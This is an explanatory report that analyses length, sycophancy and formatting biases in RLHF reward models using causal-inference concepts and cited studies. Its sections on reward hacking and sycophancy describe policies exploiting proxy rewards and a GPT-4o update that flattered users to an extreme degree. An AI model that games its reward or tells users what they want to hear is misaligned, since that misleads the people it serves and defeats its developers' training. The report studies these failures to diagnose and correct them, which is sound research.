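# Reward model biases as causal confounding: length, sycophancy and style

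## Reward models and the causal terms needed to discuss their biases

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, called the reward, which should track how good the response is. Developers train reward models on people's judgments, then use the rewards to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers use it because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers.

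Reward models often give a response a higher score than it deserves because it is longer, flatters the user, or uses bullet points and bold type. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that even state-of-the-art reward models have biases. To explain and remove these biases, some researchers use causal inference, the branch of statistics that separates what causes an outcome from what merely accompanies it. One explanation is confounding, in which length and approval go together in the training data because something else causes both. It matters whether this explanation is right, because a correction designed for confounding can fail or do damage when the link arose in some other way.

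### From pairs of responses to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, divides the basic procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimize the language model against the reward model. Each example in the preference data consists of a prompt, two responses and a preference label recording which response an annotator chose. The annotator may be a paid worker, an ordinary user or another language model.

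The reward model usually starts as a language model too. Developers add a small layer at the end that turns the model's internal representation of the text into a single number.

The labels contain choices and no numbers, so training needs something to connect the two. The usual connection is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each item has a hidden positive strength *p*, and that a judge picks item 1 over item 2 with probability p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). Writing each strength as e^r, where r is the reward, gives

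P(response 1 beats response 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten to both doesn't change it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that the probabilities also stay the same under any shift that depends only on the prompt. A reward of 7 therefore means nothing by itself, and the labels give no basis for comparing it with a reward for another prompt.

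Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. In practice this means minimizing the average, over all pairs, of

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

The loss is 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, 0.69 when the two tie, and 2.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points lower. The formula has no term for correctness or usefulness, and any feature of the text that helps predict the choice lowers the loss.

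Developers then put the scores to work in one of two ways. The common one is further training. The language model in training, which the field calls the policy and writes as π, changes so as to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is a prompt and y a response that the policy writes. The second term is a penalty. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of a reference model, usually the same model before this stage of training, and β sets the price of moving. Too much optimization without such a brake can end in repeated text or outright nonsense that nonetheless scores well. The alternative is best-of-N selection: the policy writes N responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the top one. Here the policy itself stays as it was. Both are searches for high reward, and both inherit whatever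 the reward gets wrong.

### How far counting words can go

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates what can go wrong with a hypothetical dataset in which 80% of the winning responses are longer than the responses they beat. A reward model can then reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

The arithmetic is worth following through. Take ten pairs, with the longer response winning eight, and let every pair differ by the same number of words. A reward that simply grows with the word count gives the longer response the same lead d each time. The average loss is

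−0.8 log σ(d) − 0.2 log σ(−d),

which is lowest when σ(d) = 0.8, at a lead of about 1.39. The loss there is 0.50, against 0.69 for a model that scores all responses alike. So training can make real progress, by its own measure, with a model that ignores the prompt altogether. Shuffling the questions among the answers would not change a single score.

Real datasets are less lopsided. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how often the rule "pick the longer response" agrees with the label. It agreed 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, a set of answers to general questions with human labels, 59.6% in a set of technical answers ranked by upvotes, and 63.1% in a set of synthetic dialogues. These tendencies look mild, but policies trained on a reward that depended only on length performed close to those trained on a learned reward. On WebGPT, the length-only policy beat its starting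 model in 56% of comparisons and the learned-reward policy did so in 58%. On the dialogues, the figures were 64% and 63%. This suggests that a learned reward may add little to one based only on length, although the models were small by today's standards and the judges were simulated annotators that may themselves favor longer responses, which would make the length-only policy look somewhat better than it is.

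*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) observes that a preference label records which response won but not why. The longer responses may have won because they were more complete, because the annotators skimmed and took length as a sign of effort, or because a better model happened to write them. The word counter would score 80% in each case, so its score doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Length bias, sycophancy and style bias

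In this report, quality means what the reward should track, such as correctness and usefulness for the prompt. A cue is a feature of a response, such as its length, that researchers suspect the reward model rewards but should not.

Length bias is a change in reward that comes with a response's length rather than its quality. The definition in *BiasReducer* (2026) covers a preference for shorter responses as well as longer ones. Suppose a user asks at what temperature water boils at sea level. One response is "100 °C." Another explains that at sea level the temperature at which water boils, that is, turns from a liquid into a gas, is 100 °C. The second response adds nothing relevant to the question, but a reward model with the usual bias toward longer responses scores it higher.

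Sycophancy is agreement or flattery at the expense of independent judgment, and a reward model has a sycophancy bias when it rewards it. Suppose a user writes that the capital of Australia is surely Sydney and asks for confirmation. One response corrects the user and says the capital is Canberra. The other begins "Yes, you are right" and compliments the user's grasp of geography. A biased reward model scores the second response higher. The flattery here accompanies a falsehood, but the same opening phrase can also precede a correct answer and add nothing to it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a test around this phrase in *Beyond Reward Hacking*.

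A reward model has a style bias if it scores a response higher because of its presentation. For example, two responses might explain how to restart a router in the same three steps and the same words, one as a plain paragraph and the other as a numbered list with the verbs in bold. Scoring the list higher for its formatting alone would be style bias. Such cues are easy to measure. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, line breaks, exclamation marks and the double asterisks used for bold type. Sycophancy is harder to measure because whether a sentence is sycophantic depends on what the user said first. Lambert also judges verbosity and formatting habits easier to detect and mitigate than sycophancy.

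In the router example, though, someone working on the router while reading may well find the numbered list easier to follow. If so, part of the extra reward is deserved.

### Reward hacking

A bias is a property of the scores, while reward hacking happens to a policy when developers optimize it against those scores. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write r* for what the developers want and r̃ for the proxy reward they can compute. Reward hacking occurs when optimization moves the policy toward responses that score high on r̃ while r* gets worse.

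Suppose a reward model scores a draft by its quality in points, plus one point for every hundred words. A draft of quality 7 with 100 words scores 8, but a draft of quality 6 with 300 words scores 9, so best-of-N selection returns the worse draft. Sampling more drafts makes this worse, because larger samples tend to include longer drafts. Training can have a similar effect. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a published finding that RLHF dramatically amplifies a slight length skew in preference data. The best-known case of sycophancy is from April 2025, when an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model made it flatter users to an extreme degree. Lambert recounts that when one user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", the model replied, "That's incredibly powerful." Preference data that favor supportiveness over accuracy can reinforce such behavior.

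Formal definitions of reward hacking differ in strictness. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the expected reward under one and lowers it under the other. In their example, the owner of a cleaning robot values three clean rooms equally, but the robot's proxy reward counts only the attic, so the proxy ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. They prove that when all stochastic policies are allowed, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank all policies the same way. By that standard practically every learned reward is hackable, so the definition does little to distinguish good reward models from bad ones.

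*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking more narrowly, as optimization that leaves a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy it is compared with. A policy that became wordier and also more accurate may not meet this definition, even if it is wordier than anyone would like. Length bias can therefore cancel part of an improvement without causing reward hacking in this sense.

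### The same setting as a causal graph

A causal graph is a drawing in which each variable is a point and each arrow runs from a cause to something it directly affects, with no loops. A missing arrow is also a claim, namely that there is no direct influence. For preference labels, a graph close to the one that Liu and colleagues use has these arrows:

- prompt → response
- prompt → quality, and response → quality
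- response → cue
- quality → label
- cue → label, the arrow in dispute

Quality needs an arrow from the prompt because the same response can be correct for one question and wrong for another. Word count needs no such arrow because it depends only on the text of the response. Since each label compares two responses, "quality" and "cue" refer to the differences between them. The disputed arrow is the direct annotator effect, in which the cue itself changes what annotators choose when quality is held fixed.

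Observing means looking at the data as they came, for example noting that the longer response won 80% of the time. Intervening means changing something and seeing what follows. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) describes a popular view of causation in these terms, in which a correlation is causal if changing one variable also changes the other. An experimenter could pad responses from the dataset with empty sentences and show them to new annotators. Suppose two evenly matched responses each win half the time, and padding one of them raises its share to 55%. Then padding does sway annotators, but its effect is far too small to explain the 80% by itself. The usual notation marks the difference with "do": P(win | longer) is the observed figure and P(win | do(longer)) is the experimental one.

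A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. In Bell and Wang's example, the range of the tides and the brightness of the night rise and fall together because the moon's phase affects both, but changing the tides would not change the brightness. In preference data, the common cause could be the model that wrote the response. If a stronger model writes answers that are both longer and more often correct, and annotators reward only correctness, length will predict the label without affecting it. The annotator's expertise could also be a common cause, affecting both the response and the choice. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, medical experts ask about niche topics, which leads to responses full of jargon, and their training also inclines them to like such responses.

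A **mediator** is a variable through which one thing affects another. If a user asks for the side effects of a medicine, a response long enough to cover six of them will usually be more useful than one with room for only three. Here length affects the label by adding information, which improves quality. The graph therefore needs another arrow, from the cue to quality. This path is causal, and developers want it there. Singhal and colleagues allow for it when they write that length may be a legitimate feature to optimize.

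**Direct effect.** The total effect of length includes the path through quality, and the direct effect leaves it out. The version that matters most here is the controlled direct effect, the effect of one variable when another is held at a fixed value. For length, with quality fixed at some level q, it is

P(win | do(long, quality = q)) − P(win | do(short, quality = q)).

Two experiments that change the length of a response can therefore measure different effects. Padding a response with empty sentences roughly measures the direct effect of length, if the padding does not make the response worse to read. Asking the writer for 300 words instead of 100 also measures the effect of whatever the writer does with the extra space.

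A **collider** is a variable that two arrows enter in a causal graph, as quality and the cue may both enter the label. Looking only at cases with a particular value of a collider can create a correlation between its causes, even if neither affects the other and they share no common cause. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of good long, good short, poor long and poor short responses, so that length and quality are unrelated. If a filter removes the poor short responses, every remaining short response is good but only half of the long ones are, so length is now correlated with poor quality. This is called **selection**, because the correlation comes from which examples entered the dataset. Such filtering is common. For its evaluation data, *BiasReducer* keeps only examples with a decisive human preference, and an annotator can be decisive because of a gap in quality or a striking cue. Knowing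 the filter isn't enough to tell how much it distorts a given dataset.

A **counterfactual** concerns one case that has already happened, whereas an intervention usually concerns an average over many cases. An example is whether an annotator who chose a response would still have chosen it if it had been fifty words shorter and otherwise the same. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe this using potential outcomes. In principle, each annotator has a label for every pair she might have seen, but the data contain only the label for the pair she did see. Collecting more data cannot directly reveal the missing labels.

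The reward model itself is much easier to test, because it is a program and anyone with access to it can score both versions of the response. The difficulty is in writing the second version. Padding a response is easy, but as Wang, Zhao and colleagues remark, it is very hard to turn a response of length 100 into the one that would have existed at length 50.

### "Spurious" and "confounded"

Machine-learning papers tend to call the link between a cue and the label spurious. Bell and Wang explain that the word has a settled meaning in statistics, where it describes a correlation that is not causal and arose by chance or from a third variable. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, starts from much the same definition, which covers both coincidence and confounding. But Bell and Wang found very few machine-learning papers that relied on a formal causal definition. Researchers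 called a correlation spurious when they did not want a model to use it, because it was irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, was not what a human would use, or could do harm.

In reward modeling, a correlation can be spurious in one of these two senses but not the other. Wang, Zhao and colleagues treat length and sycophancy as spurious factors, yet their causal diagram has a direct arrow from the spurious factor to the label, to represent biased annotators. If that arrow exists, length is a cause of the labels, so the correlation is unwanted but causal, and a statistician would have no reason to call it spurious. Wang, Zhao and colleagues partly concede this in a footnote, where they say that the "true" causality the method should learn is whatever the user believes to be true.

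In this looser sense, a spurious correlation is one that somebody does not want. Calling it confounded is a claim about how it arose, which evidence can refute and which helps developers choose a remedy. If stronger models wrote the longer responses and annotators cared only about correctness, the link between length and preference should disappear when responses of equal quality are compared. If annotators like length itself, the link remains in that comparison, and developers have to estimate the effect and subtract it, or change what annotators do. If length reflects useful content, removing its effect from the reward lowers the reward for fuller answers as well as padded ones. If filtering the data created the link, developers need to sample differently. A single dataset can contain all of these mechanisms, in a different mixture for length than for flattery or bold type.

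## Deciding whether length, flattery and formatting are confounders

Two comparisons from the previous section help distinguish the mechanisms that can link a cue to the label. Annotators can judge responses in which only the cue has changed, or researchers can look only at pairs of equally good responses.

### Four mechanisms and their remedies

With length as the cue, the comparisons would come out as follows.

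| How the link arose | Annotators' choices when only length changes | Link among responses of equal quality | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause: a stronger model writes longer and better responses | Stay the same | Disappears | Compare responses of equal quality, or responses from the same model |
| Direct annotator effect: annotators like length itself | Change | Remains | Subtract the effect, or change the annotators or their instructions |
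| Mediation: length carries information | Stay the same | Disappears | Keep the reward that comes through quality |
| Selection: some comparisons never entered the dataset | Stay the same | Depends on the filter | Sample differently, or reweight the data |

Common cause and mediation look identical in the two middle columns, but they need opposite remedies because length deserves reward only under mediation. An experiment on the writer can tell them apart. When a weak model is told to write 300 words instead of 150, its answers improve if the extra space holds information, but not if length only accompanies skill.

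A common cause, such as the strength of the model, can produce a sizable link between length and preference even when annotators ignore length. Suppose a strong model writes 300-word answers that are correct 80% of the time, and a weak model writes 150-word answers that are correct 50% of the time. Annotators choose the correct answer, and choose at random when both are right or both are wrong. The strong model's longer answer then wins 65% of the comparisons. That is a stronger link than in any of the datasets that Singhal and colleagues measured.

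Real votes show a similar pattern. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzes about 127,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. An answer whose average sentence was one standard deviation longer than its rival's had 23.7% higher odds of winning. Once the analysis accounted for which of 116 models wrote each answer, the figure fell to 2.3%, too small to distinguish from zero. Models that write long sentences were apparently winning for other reasons.

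If length, flattery or formatting directly affects annotators' judgments, there may be no common cause to adjust for. The reward model predicts the labels correctly, as it was trained to do, so any objection is to the labels. Developers then have to decide whether annotators are right to let that feature affect their judgments.

Selection is the easiest of the four to overlook. Suppose half of users like bulleted lists and half don't, but those who like them vote whenever a list appears, while the others leave without voting. The recorded votes will favor lists, and comparing responses of equal quality won't remove this bias, because differences in quality didn't cause it. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) acknowledges a version of this problem in Arena, the best-known website that collects such votes. Voting there is optional,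 and people may vote more often when they see an answer they like. Fradkin and colleagues therefore have to assume that the people who voted on different responses had the same mix of tastes.

Changing only the cue is also hard in practice. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite responses, with separate instructions for each cue. To make a response vaguer, it tells the model to touch on more aspects of the topic without enough detail about any of them. To make a response less vague, it tells the model to be precise at roughly the same length, which stops length from changing along with vagueness. But a response that is vague in this sense also contains less information. Annotators who prefer the original may do so because it has more detail, and may not object to the vague style.

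### Can a property of the response be a confounder?

Strictly speaking, length is not a confounder of the response and the label, though papers on reward models often call it one. A confounder has to cause both, but length is measured from the finished text, so in a causal graph the arrow runs from the response to its length.

*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), an early paper on length bias, draws a graph in which the prompt and response, (x, y), and a nuisance feature z, here length, both influence the reward. It calls z a potential confounding factor and suggests that z may be correlated with (x, y) because they share a causal parent, or because of bias in data collection, such as annotators who tend to favor longer sentences. If there is a shared parent, that parent is the confounder and length is only one of its effects. If annotators favor longer sentences, length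 affects the label directly, but this implies nothing about how length relates to the rest of the response. The paper later applies the word "confounder" to (x, y) instead. This matters little for the method, which trains a small second model to absorb whatever length predicts, because that needs only a correlation.

Liu and colleagues avoid the problem because the cue in their graph is downstream of the responses, so it cannot be a common cause of the responses and anything else. They also prove that preference data are not always enough to determine whether the disputed arrow from the cue to the label exists. For instance, if the cue and quality are perfectly correlated, a model with the arrow and a model without it fit the labels equally well.

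In the graph of Wang, Zhao and colleagues, the spurious factor Z influences parts of the prompt-response pair and also has a direct arrow to the label. This makes Z a common cause in the graph, but length does not fit both arrows. The actual word count can sway an annotator, but it cannot influence the text whose words it counts. An earlier factor, such as an instruction to write at length, does shape the text, but it can affect the label only through that text because the annotator never sees the instruction. A person's trait can fit both arrows when the same person writes the prompt and judges the responses, as with the medical experts described earlier.

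One way to defend the claim that length is a confounder is to treat length as a rough proxy for an upstream variable, usually the model that wrote the response or the instruction it received. The upstream variable is then the confounder. Adjusting for length would remove only part of the confounding, because two models can write equally long answers of very different quality. If the dataset records which model wrote each response, it makes more sense to adjust for the model.

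The other way is to change the question. Instead of asking how length affects the label, ask how *quality* affects it, which is closer to what a reward model should learn. In Liu and colleagues' graph, quality and length both come from the responses, and both may influence the label. So there is a path that connects quality to the label without being an effect of quality:

quality ← responses → length → label.

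Comparing responses of equal length blocks this path, so many statisticians would accept calling length a confounder here, even though the common cause is the responses rather than their length. If longer responses are also better because they contain more information, length causes both quality and the label, which makes it a confounder in the full sense.

Either way, the path exists only if length has its own arrow to the label. On this reading, length confounds the effect of quality only if annotators respond to length itself. Length bias can therefore be both confounding and an annotator preference, since the preference is what makes length a confounder of quality. In the example of the strong and the weak model, annotators ignore length, and the effect of length is instead confounded by which model wrote the response.

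### Length

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) make the most direct attempt to find out why longer responses win. They assume that the quality an annotator perceives is the sum of two parts, desirability and information mass. Desirability includes correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and by definition does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, and it tends to grow with length. They measure it with conditional entropy, which is roughly how much the response adds beyond what the prompt already determines.

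In the test, GPT-4 answered the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, a standard benchmark, under various instructions. GPT-4 then compared each answer with its own ordinary answer to the same prompt, so a 50% win rate means no difference. One set of instructions changed desirability while keeping the information mass about the same. Biased, inconsistent, illogical and toxic answers all fell well below 50%, and so did verbose answers full of broad and unrelated detail. The most telling condition used the ordinary answer pasted three times in a row, which lost to the single copy despite being three times as long with the same information.

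Another set of instructions changed how much information the answers contained. GPT-4's answers won 65.8% of the time when it was instructed to be detailed and 16.0% when it was instructed to be concise. Twenty-five people from the technology industry with expertise in language models judged the same comparisons and also favored the detailed answers, which won 61.6% of the time, compared with 10.8% for the concise ones.

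Pasting the answer three times adds length without adding content, while asking for detail also changes the content. Pasting lowered the win rate and asking for detail raised it, as mediation predicts. But pasting is a crude test of length alone, because the repetition is obvious and annoyance at it could hide a mild preference for length. Subtler padding might still raise the win rate.

Hu and colleagues also requested answers within fixed length ranges. Against ordinary answers averaging 364 words, the win rate was 20.7% for answers of about 146 words, 47.3% at 355, 62.6% at 541 and 71.2% at 708. At 913 words it fell to 67.0%, although the information measure kept rising. They attribute the drop to lower desirability, such as less consistency. They may be right, but the decomposition is flexible, since desirability can account for any result that information mass does not. Entropy also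 doesn't distinguish information the user needed from information nobody asked for.

Hu and colleagues also scored the answers with ten public reward models. All ten ranked detailed answers above ordinary ones and ordinary ones above concise ones, as the human judges had. Hu and colleagues present this as length bias in the reward models, but the ranking doesn't show bias unless the human judges were wrong too. Scoring the triple-pasted answers would have been a better test.

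GPT-4 was the main annotator here, and its judgments sometimes differ from people's. When the question was whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 rated a very long answer above a shorter one, but the human judges preferred the shorter one. Length may therefore have a direct effect on labels from language models that it wouldn't have on human labels.

Votes from Arena give a better idea of what users do. Fradkin and colleagues analyzed about 128,000 comparisons from 2024 and 2025. A language model scored the factual accuracy of each response from 0 to 10. Their statistical model of users' choices included this score, thirteen features of the response and the identity of the model that wrote it. If only length differs, a response one standard deviation longer wins 60% of the time. A perfectly accurate response beats one that scores 7 only 57% of the time. An estimated 9% of users prefer shorter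 responses.

Because the analysis includes the identity of the writing model, the 60% can't come from stronger models simply writing more. This largely rules out model strength, as a common cause of length and winning, as the whole explanation. It leaves open how much of the effect is mediated by quality and how much is direct, because accuracy is only part of quality, and a fully accurate response can leave out half of what the user needed. Zilinskas and colleagues find a pattern that fits mediation in the French votes. Among shorter answers, a lead of one standard deviation in length goes with 44.6% higher odds of winning, but among longer answers the figure is 6.3%. This could be because the first few hundred words probably contain most of what a user wants to know, but a simple preference for length could also weaken as answers grow.

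### Sycophancy

The classic evidence that sycophancy is rewarded in preference data comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The study used 15,000 pairs of responses from hh-rlhf, a dataset in which crowdworkers for the AI company Anthropic had chosen the more helpful response. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's stated beliefs. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted the human choice for 71.3% of the pairs held out from fitting, about as often as a preference model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

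A single feature changed the probability of winning by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and truthfulness also helped a response win. Because the regression holds the other features fixed, including truthfulness, its estimate for belief-matching is closer to a direct effect on annotators' choices than a raw count would be. But GPT-4 supplied the truthfulness ratings, and where it missed that the agreeing response was also the correct one, the regression would have attributed to agreement a win that was due to correctness.

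This matters because users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, also studied hh-rlhf, along with Arena votes and Community Alignment, a set of judgments from five countries. A language model rated how much each response agreed with the user, from strong challenge to explicit validation, and separately judged whether the user's claim was valid. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable response, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

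| User's claim | hh-rlhf | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

On hh-rlhf, the preferred response is the more agreeable one 55% of the time, counting ties as half. This effect is about the same size as the one Sharma and colleagues found. Bhattacharjee and colleagues differ from them mainly in how they interpret it. They point out that much of the preference for agreement appears where agreement is appropriate, and conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that annotators teach models to flatter.

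A reward model could still learn sycophancy from annotators who don't care about agreement. Suppose users who state a belief are right 80% of the time, and annotators always choose the correct response. The agreeing response then wins 80% of the comparisons. A reward model that can't distinguish true beliefs from false ones will do well by rewarding agreement, and it will then reward agreement even when the user is wrong. The annotators aren't biased, since opening a response with "you are right" would not change their choices. The reward model just hasn't learned which prompts call for agreement. The remedy is to include more prompts in which the user is mistaken, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend rebalancing the data by the validity of the claim.

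That explanation fails for the invalid claims in the Arena column, where the preference for agreement is strongest. The simplest alternative is that people like being told they are right. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Cheng and others in which users rated sycophantic models as higher in quality and trusted them more. Users seem to like agreement with their views or conduct more than a positive tone, which raises a response's chance of winning only to about 51% in Fradkin and colleagues' estimates.

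Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, suggest a different possibility, which they call self-agreement. An annotator who shares the user's misconception will choose the response that repeats it because it looks correct. When the annotator also wrote the prompt, as on Arena, this is confounding in the strict sense, because the same belief determines both the vote and what the prompt asserts, and so which response counts as agreeing. Having someone else label the responses would break this link. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training on labels from the people who wrote the prompts produces more sycophantic models than training on independent labels.

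For moral claims in the table, the gap is widest on Arena, which is consistent with this, but the evidence is weak. For contested factual claims, the gap is slightly larger in hh-rlhf (9.8) than on Arena (7.8). The datasets also differ in their prompts, models and annotation tasks.

**From a mild preference to a sycophantic model.** Whatever its source, a small tilt in the labels can have large effects. Shapira and colleagues start from the policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty. In theory, it gives each response a probability proportional to

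π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β).

Suppose the reference model agrees with a certain false claim 30% of the time, and annotators prefer agreement to correction in 55% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 55% preference corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.2. If every agreeing response has this advantage over every correction, and β is 0.1, then training multiplies the odds of agreement by e², about 7.4, and the new policy agrees 76% of the time. With β at 1, it would agree only 34% of the time.

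The size of the lead depends on the average log-odds with which annotators choose agreement over correction, and this average can be negative even if agreement wins most pairs. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of pair, and agreement wins 60% of the time in nine of them and 1% of the time in the other. The average log-odds are then slightly negative, and weak optimization makes the policy less sycophantic. A few agreeing responses that annotators find intolerable can therefore offset many that they mildly like.

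To see how common a positive lead is, Shapira and colleagues used prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. As N grew, best-of-N selection chose agreeing responses more often on those prompts and less often on the rest.

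They conclude that sycophancy is a feature of the preference distribution and not a failure of reward modeling. The theory supports this more than the experiment does. In the theory, the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, so any bias in its rewards must come from the annotators. The public reward models had neither, and a model that can't identify the right answer may reward agreement because users are usually right. The experiment shows that the rewards are biased but doesn't trace the bias to particular annotators.

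When the annotator is a language model, an experimenter can change its preferences by changing its instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make an automated judge favor sycophancy. They then trained one small model against grading instructions that emphasized these values and another against instructions that suppressed them. Emphasizing the values raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points, while randomly chosen values raised it in some cases and lowered it in others. This is a direct annotator effect that the developers wrote into the instructions.

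If annotators prefer agreement to truth, no adjustment for confounding will recover a preference for truth, because the labels don't contain one. Developers have to use an outside standard, for example by penalizing agreement on prompts where they know the user is wrong. Overruling the annotators this way may well be justified, but it is a value judgment rather than a statistical correction.

### Formatting

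Formatting has the best evidence of a common cause. In the French votes, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 29.1% higher odds of winning before Zilinskas and colleagues accounted for the model that wrote it, and 11.0% higher odds afterwards. Both figures also account for length, vocabulary and other formatting. More than half of bold text's apparent advantage therefore came from stable differences between models. Lists no longer had a detectable advantage after the same adjustment, with 1.7% higher odds of winning.

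The remaining 11% would raise a 50% win rate to about 53%. The estimates from Arena are similar. With accuracy, length and the model that wrote the response held fixed, one standard deviation more bold text gives a win rate of between 51% and 52%, and the average effects of lists and headers are smaller. So people seem to prefer some formatting, but only slightly on average.

Users disagree about formatting more than the average preference suggests. Among users with average tastes, a response with a table beats an otherwise identical one without it 54% of the time, yet an estimated 42% of users prefer the response without the table, and 46% dislike emoji. A reward model that gives a single score for everyone can match the average and still be wrong for almost half of users. Removing the effect of tables from the reward would not fix this, because the reward would no longer reflect the preferences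 of users who like tables.

Formatting may also make a response more useful. Bold text was associated with 38.9% higher odds of winning the vote for requests for advice and 34.7% higher odds for summaries, where emphasis helps a reader find the main point. For translations, where emphasis has no obvious use, the odds were 11.8% lower, though that group was small and the uncertainty large. But the advantage of bold text was only 3.1% when users voted after several turns of conversation, compared with 15.8% when they voted after one. Perhaps bold text makes a good first impression that fades as people read on. However, users choose whether to continue, so those who do may differ from those who stop after one turn, and may ask different questions.

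If formatting were pure bias, correcting the votes for it should bring a ranking of the models closer to their results on tests of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues tried this with seven benchmarks. The correlation fell slightly on all seven (from 0.717 to 0.703 on a broad index of capabilities, for example), but each drop was small enough to be due to chance. This doesn't support the idea that correcting for formatting reveals the better models, although standard benchmarks mostly test whether an answer is right and wouldn't detect a gain in readability. They conclude that separating presentation that sways voters from presentation that improves answers requires an experiment that varies the formatting and keeps the content fixed.

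Optimization can enlarge even a small preference, whatever its origin. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents a dataset of human judgments, reports that a policy trained with its English reward model used substantially more headers, bold text and list items.

### A verdict for each cue

The effect of **length** is probably a mixture of mediation and a direct effect on annotators. There is good evidence that stronger models don't fully explain the preference for longer responses, because it persists on Arena after accounting for the model. The evidence for mediation is moderate and relies heavily on GPT-4 as a judge. The size of the direct effect on human annotators is still unclear. Calling length a confounder is defensible when the question is how quality affects the label, but only to the extent that this direct effect exists.

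**Sycophancy** is mostly not a confounder. There is fairly good evidence from several datasets that annotators modestly prefer agreement, and some of that preference is appropriate because the user is right. The exception is self-agreement, where the annotator's own belief is a true confounder. This idea is plausible but was proposed as a conjecture, and it applies most clearly to datasets in which people judge answers to their own prompts.

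Formatting fits the confounding account best, at least for bold text. Which model wrote the response accounts for more than half of the raw association between bold text and preference, though this finding comes from a single large observational study in French. After adjusting for the model, a small average preference for bold text remains, and tastes vary widely. The evidence doesn't show whether that preference is a bias or a reasonable preference for more readable text.

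## Checking whether the preference data can separate cue from quality

Developers rarely run an experiment for every bias they suspect. They usually have a file of prompts, responses and choices, and want to learn from it what annotators would choose if a response were shorter or less flattering. An effect is identified if the data, together with stated assumptions, allow only one value for it. Collecting more data of the same kind does not make an effect identified. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language-model judge that favors long responses, with no unbiased human labels for comparison. Using that judge on more examples gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

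### When recorded choices match an experiment

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat each prompt with its two responses as a treatment, as in a drug trial, and the annotator's choice as the outcome. Let L(x; y, y′) be 1 if an annotator would choose y over y′ for prompt x, and 0 otherwise. The recorded choices answer the experimental question if

E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′].

The left side is the share of all annotators who would choose y if everyone had to judge this pair. The right side is the share who chose y among those who did judge it. The two are equal if the data satisfy three assumptions.

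Consistency means that the recorded label is the choice the annotator would make for that pair. It fails if something besides the prompt and responses changes the choice. For example, if half of the annotators were told to reward detail and nobody recorded which half, there would be no single answer to how an annotator would judge a given pair.

The next assumption, no unobserved confounding, is that the people who judged a pair don't differ from those who didn't in ways that affect their choice. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress that this concerns who scores the texts, not what the texts contain. The assumption fails when the medical experts from earlier judge answers to their own questions. Nearly all the labels on jargon-filled answers then come from people who like jargon, so those labels are a poor guide to what other users would choose. If the dataset records who is an expert, developers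 can estimate each group's preferences separately.

Overlap, also called positivity, means that every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of occurring. If developers separate the annotators into groups, overlap has to hold within each group. This condition cannot realistically be met for raw text, because most pairs appear only once, to one annotator, and a reward model has to score responses that nobody has judged.

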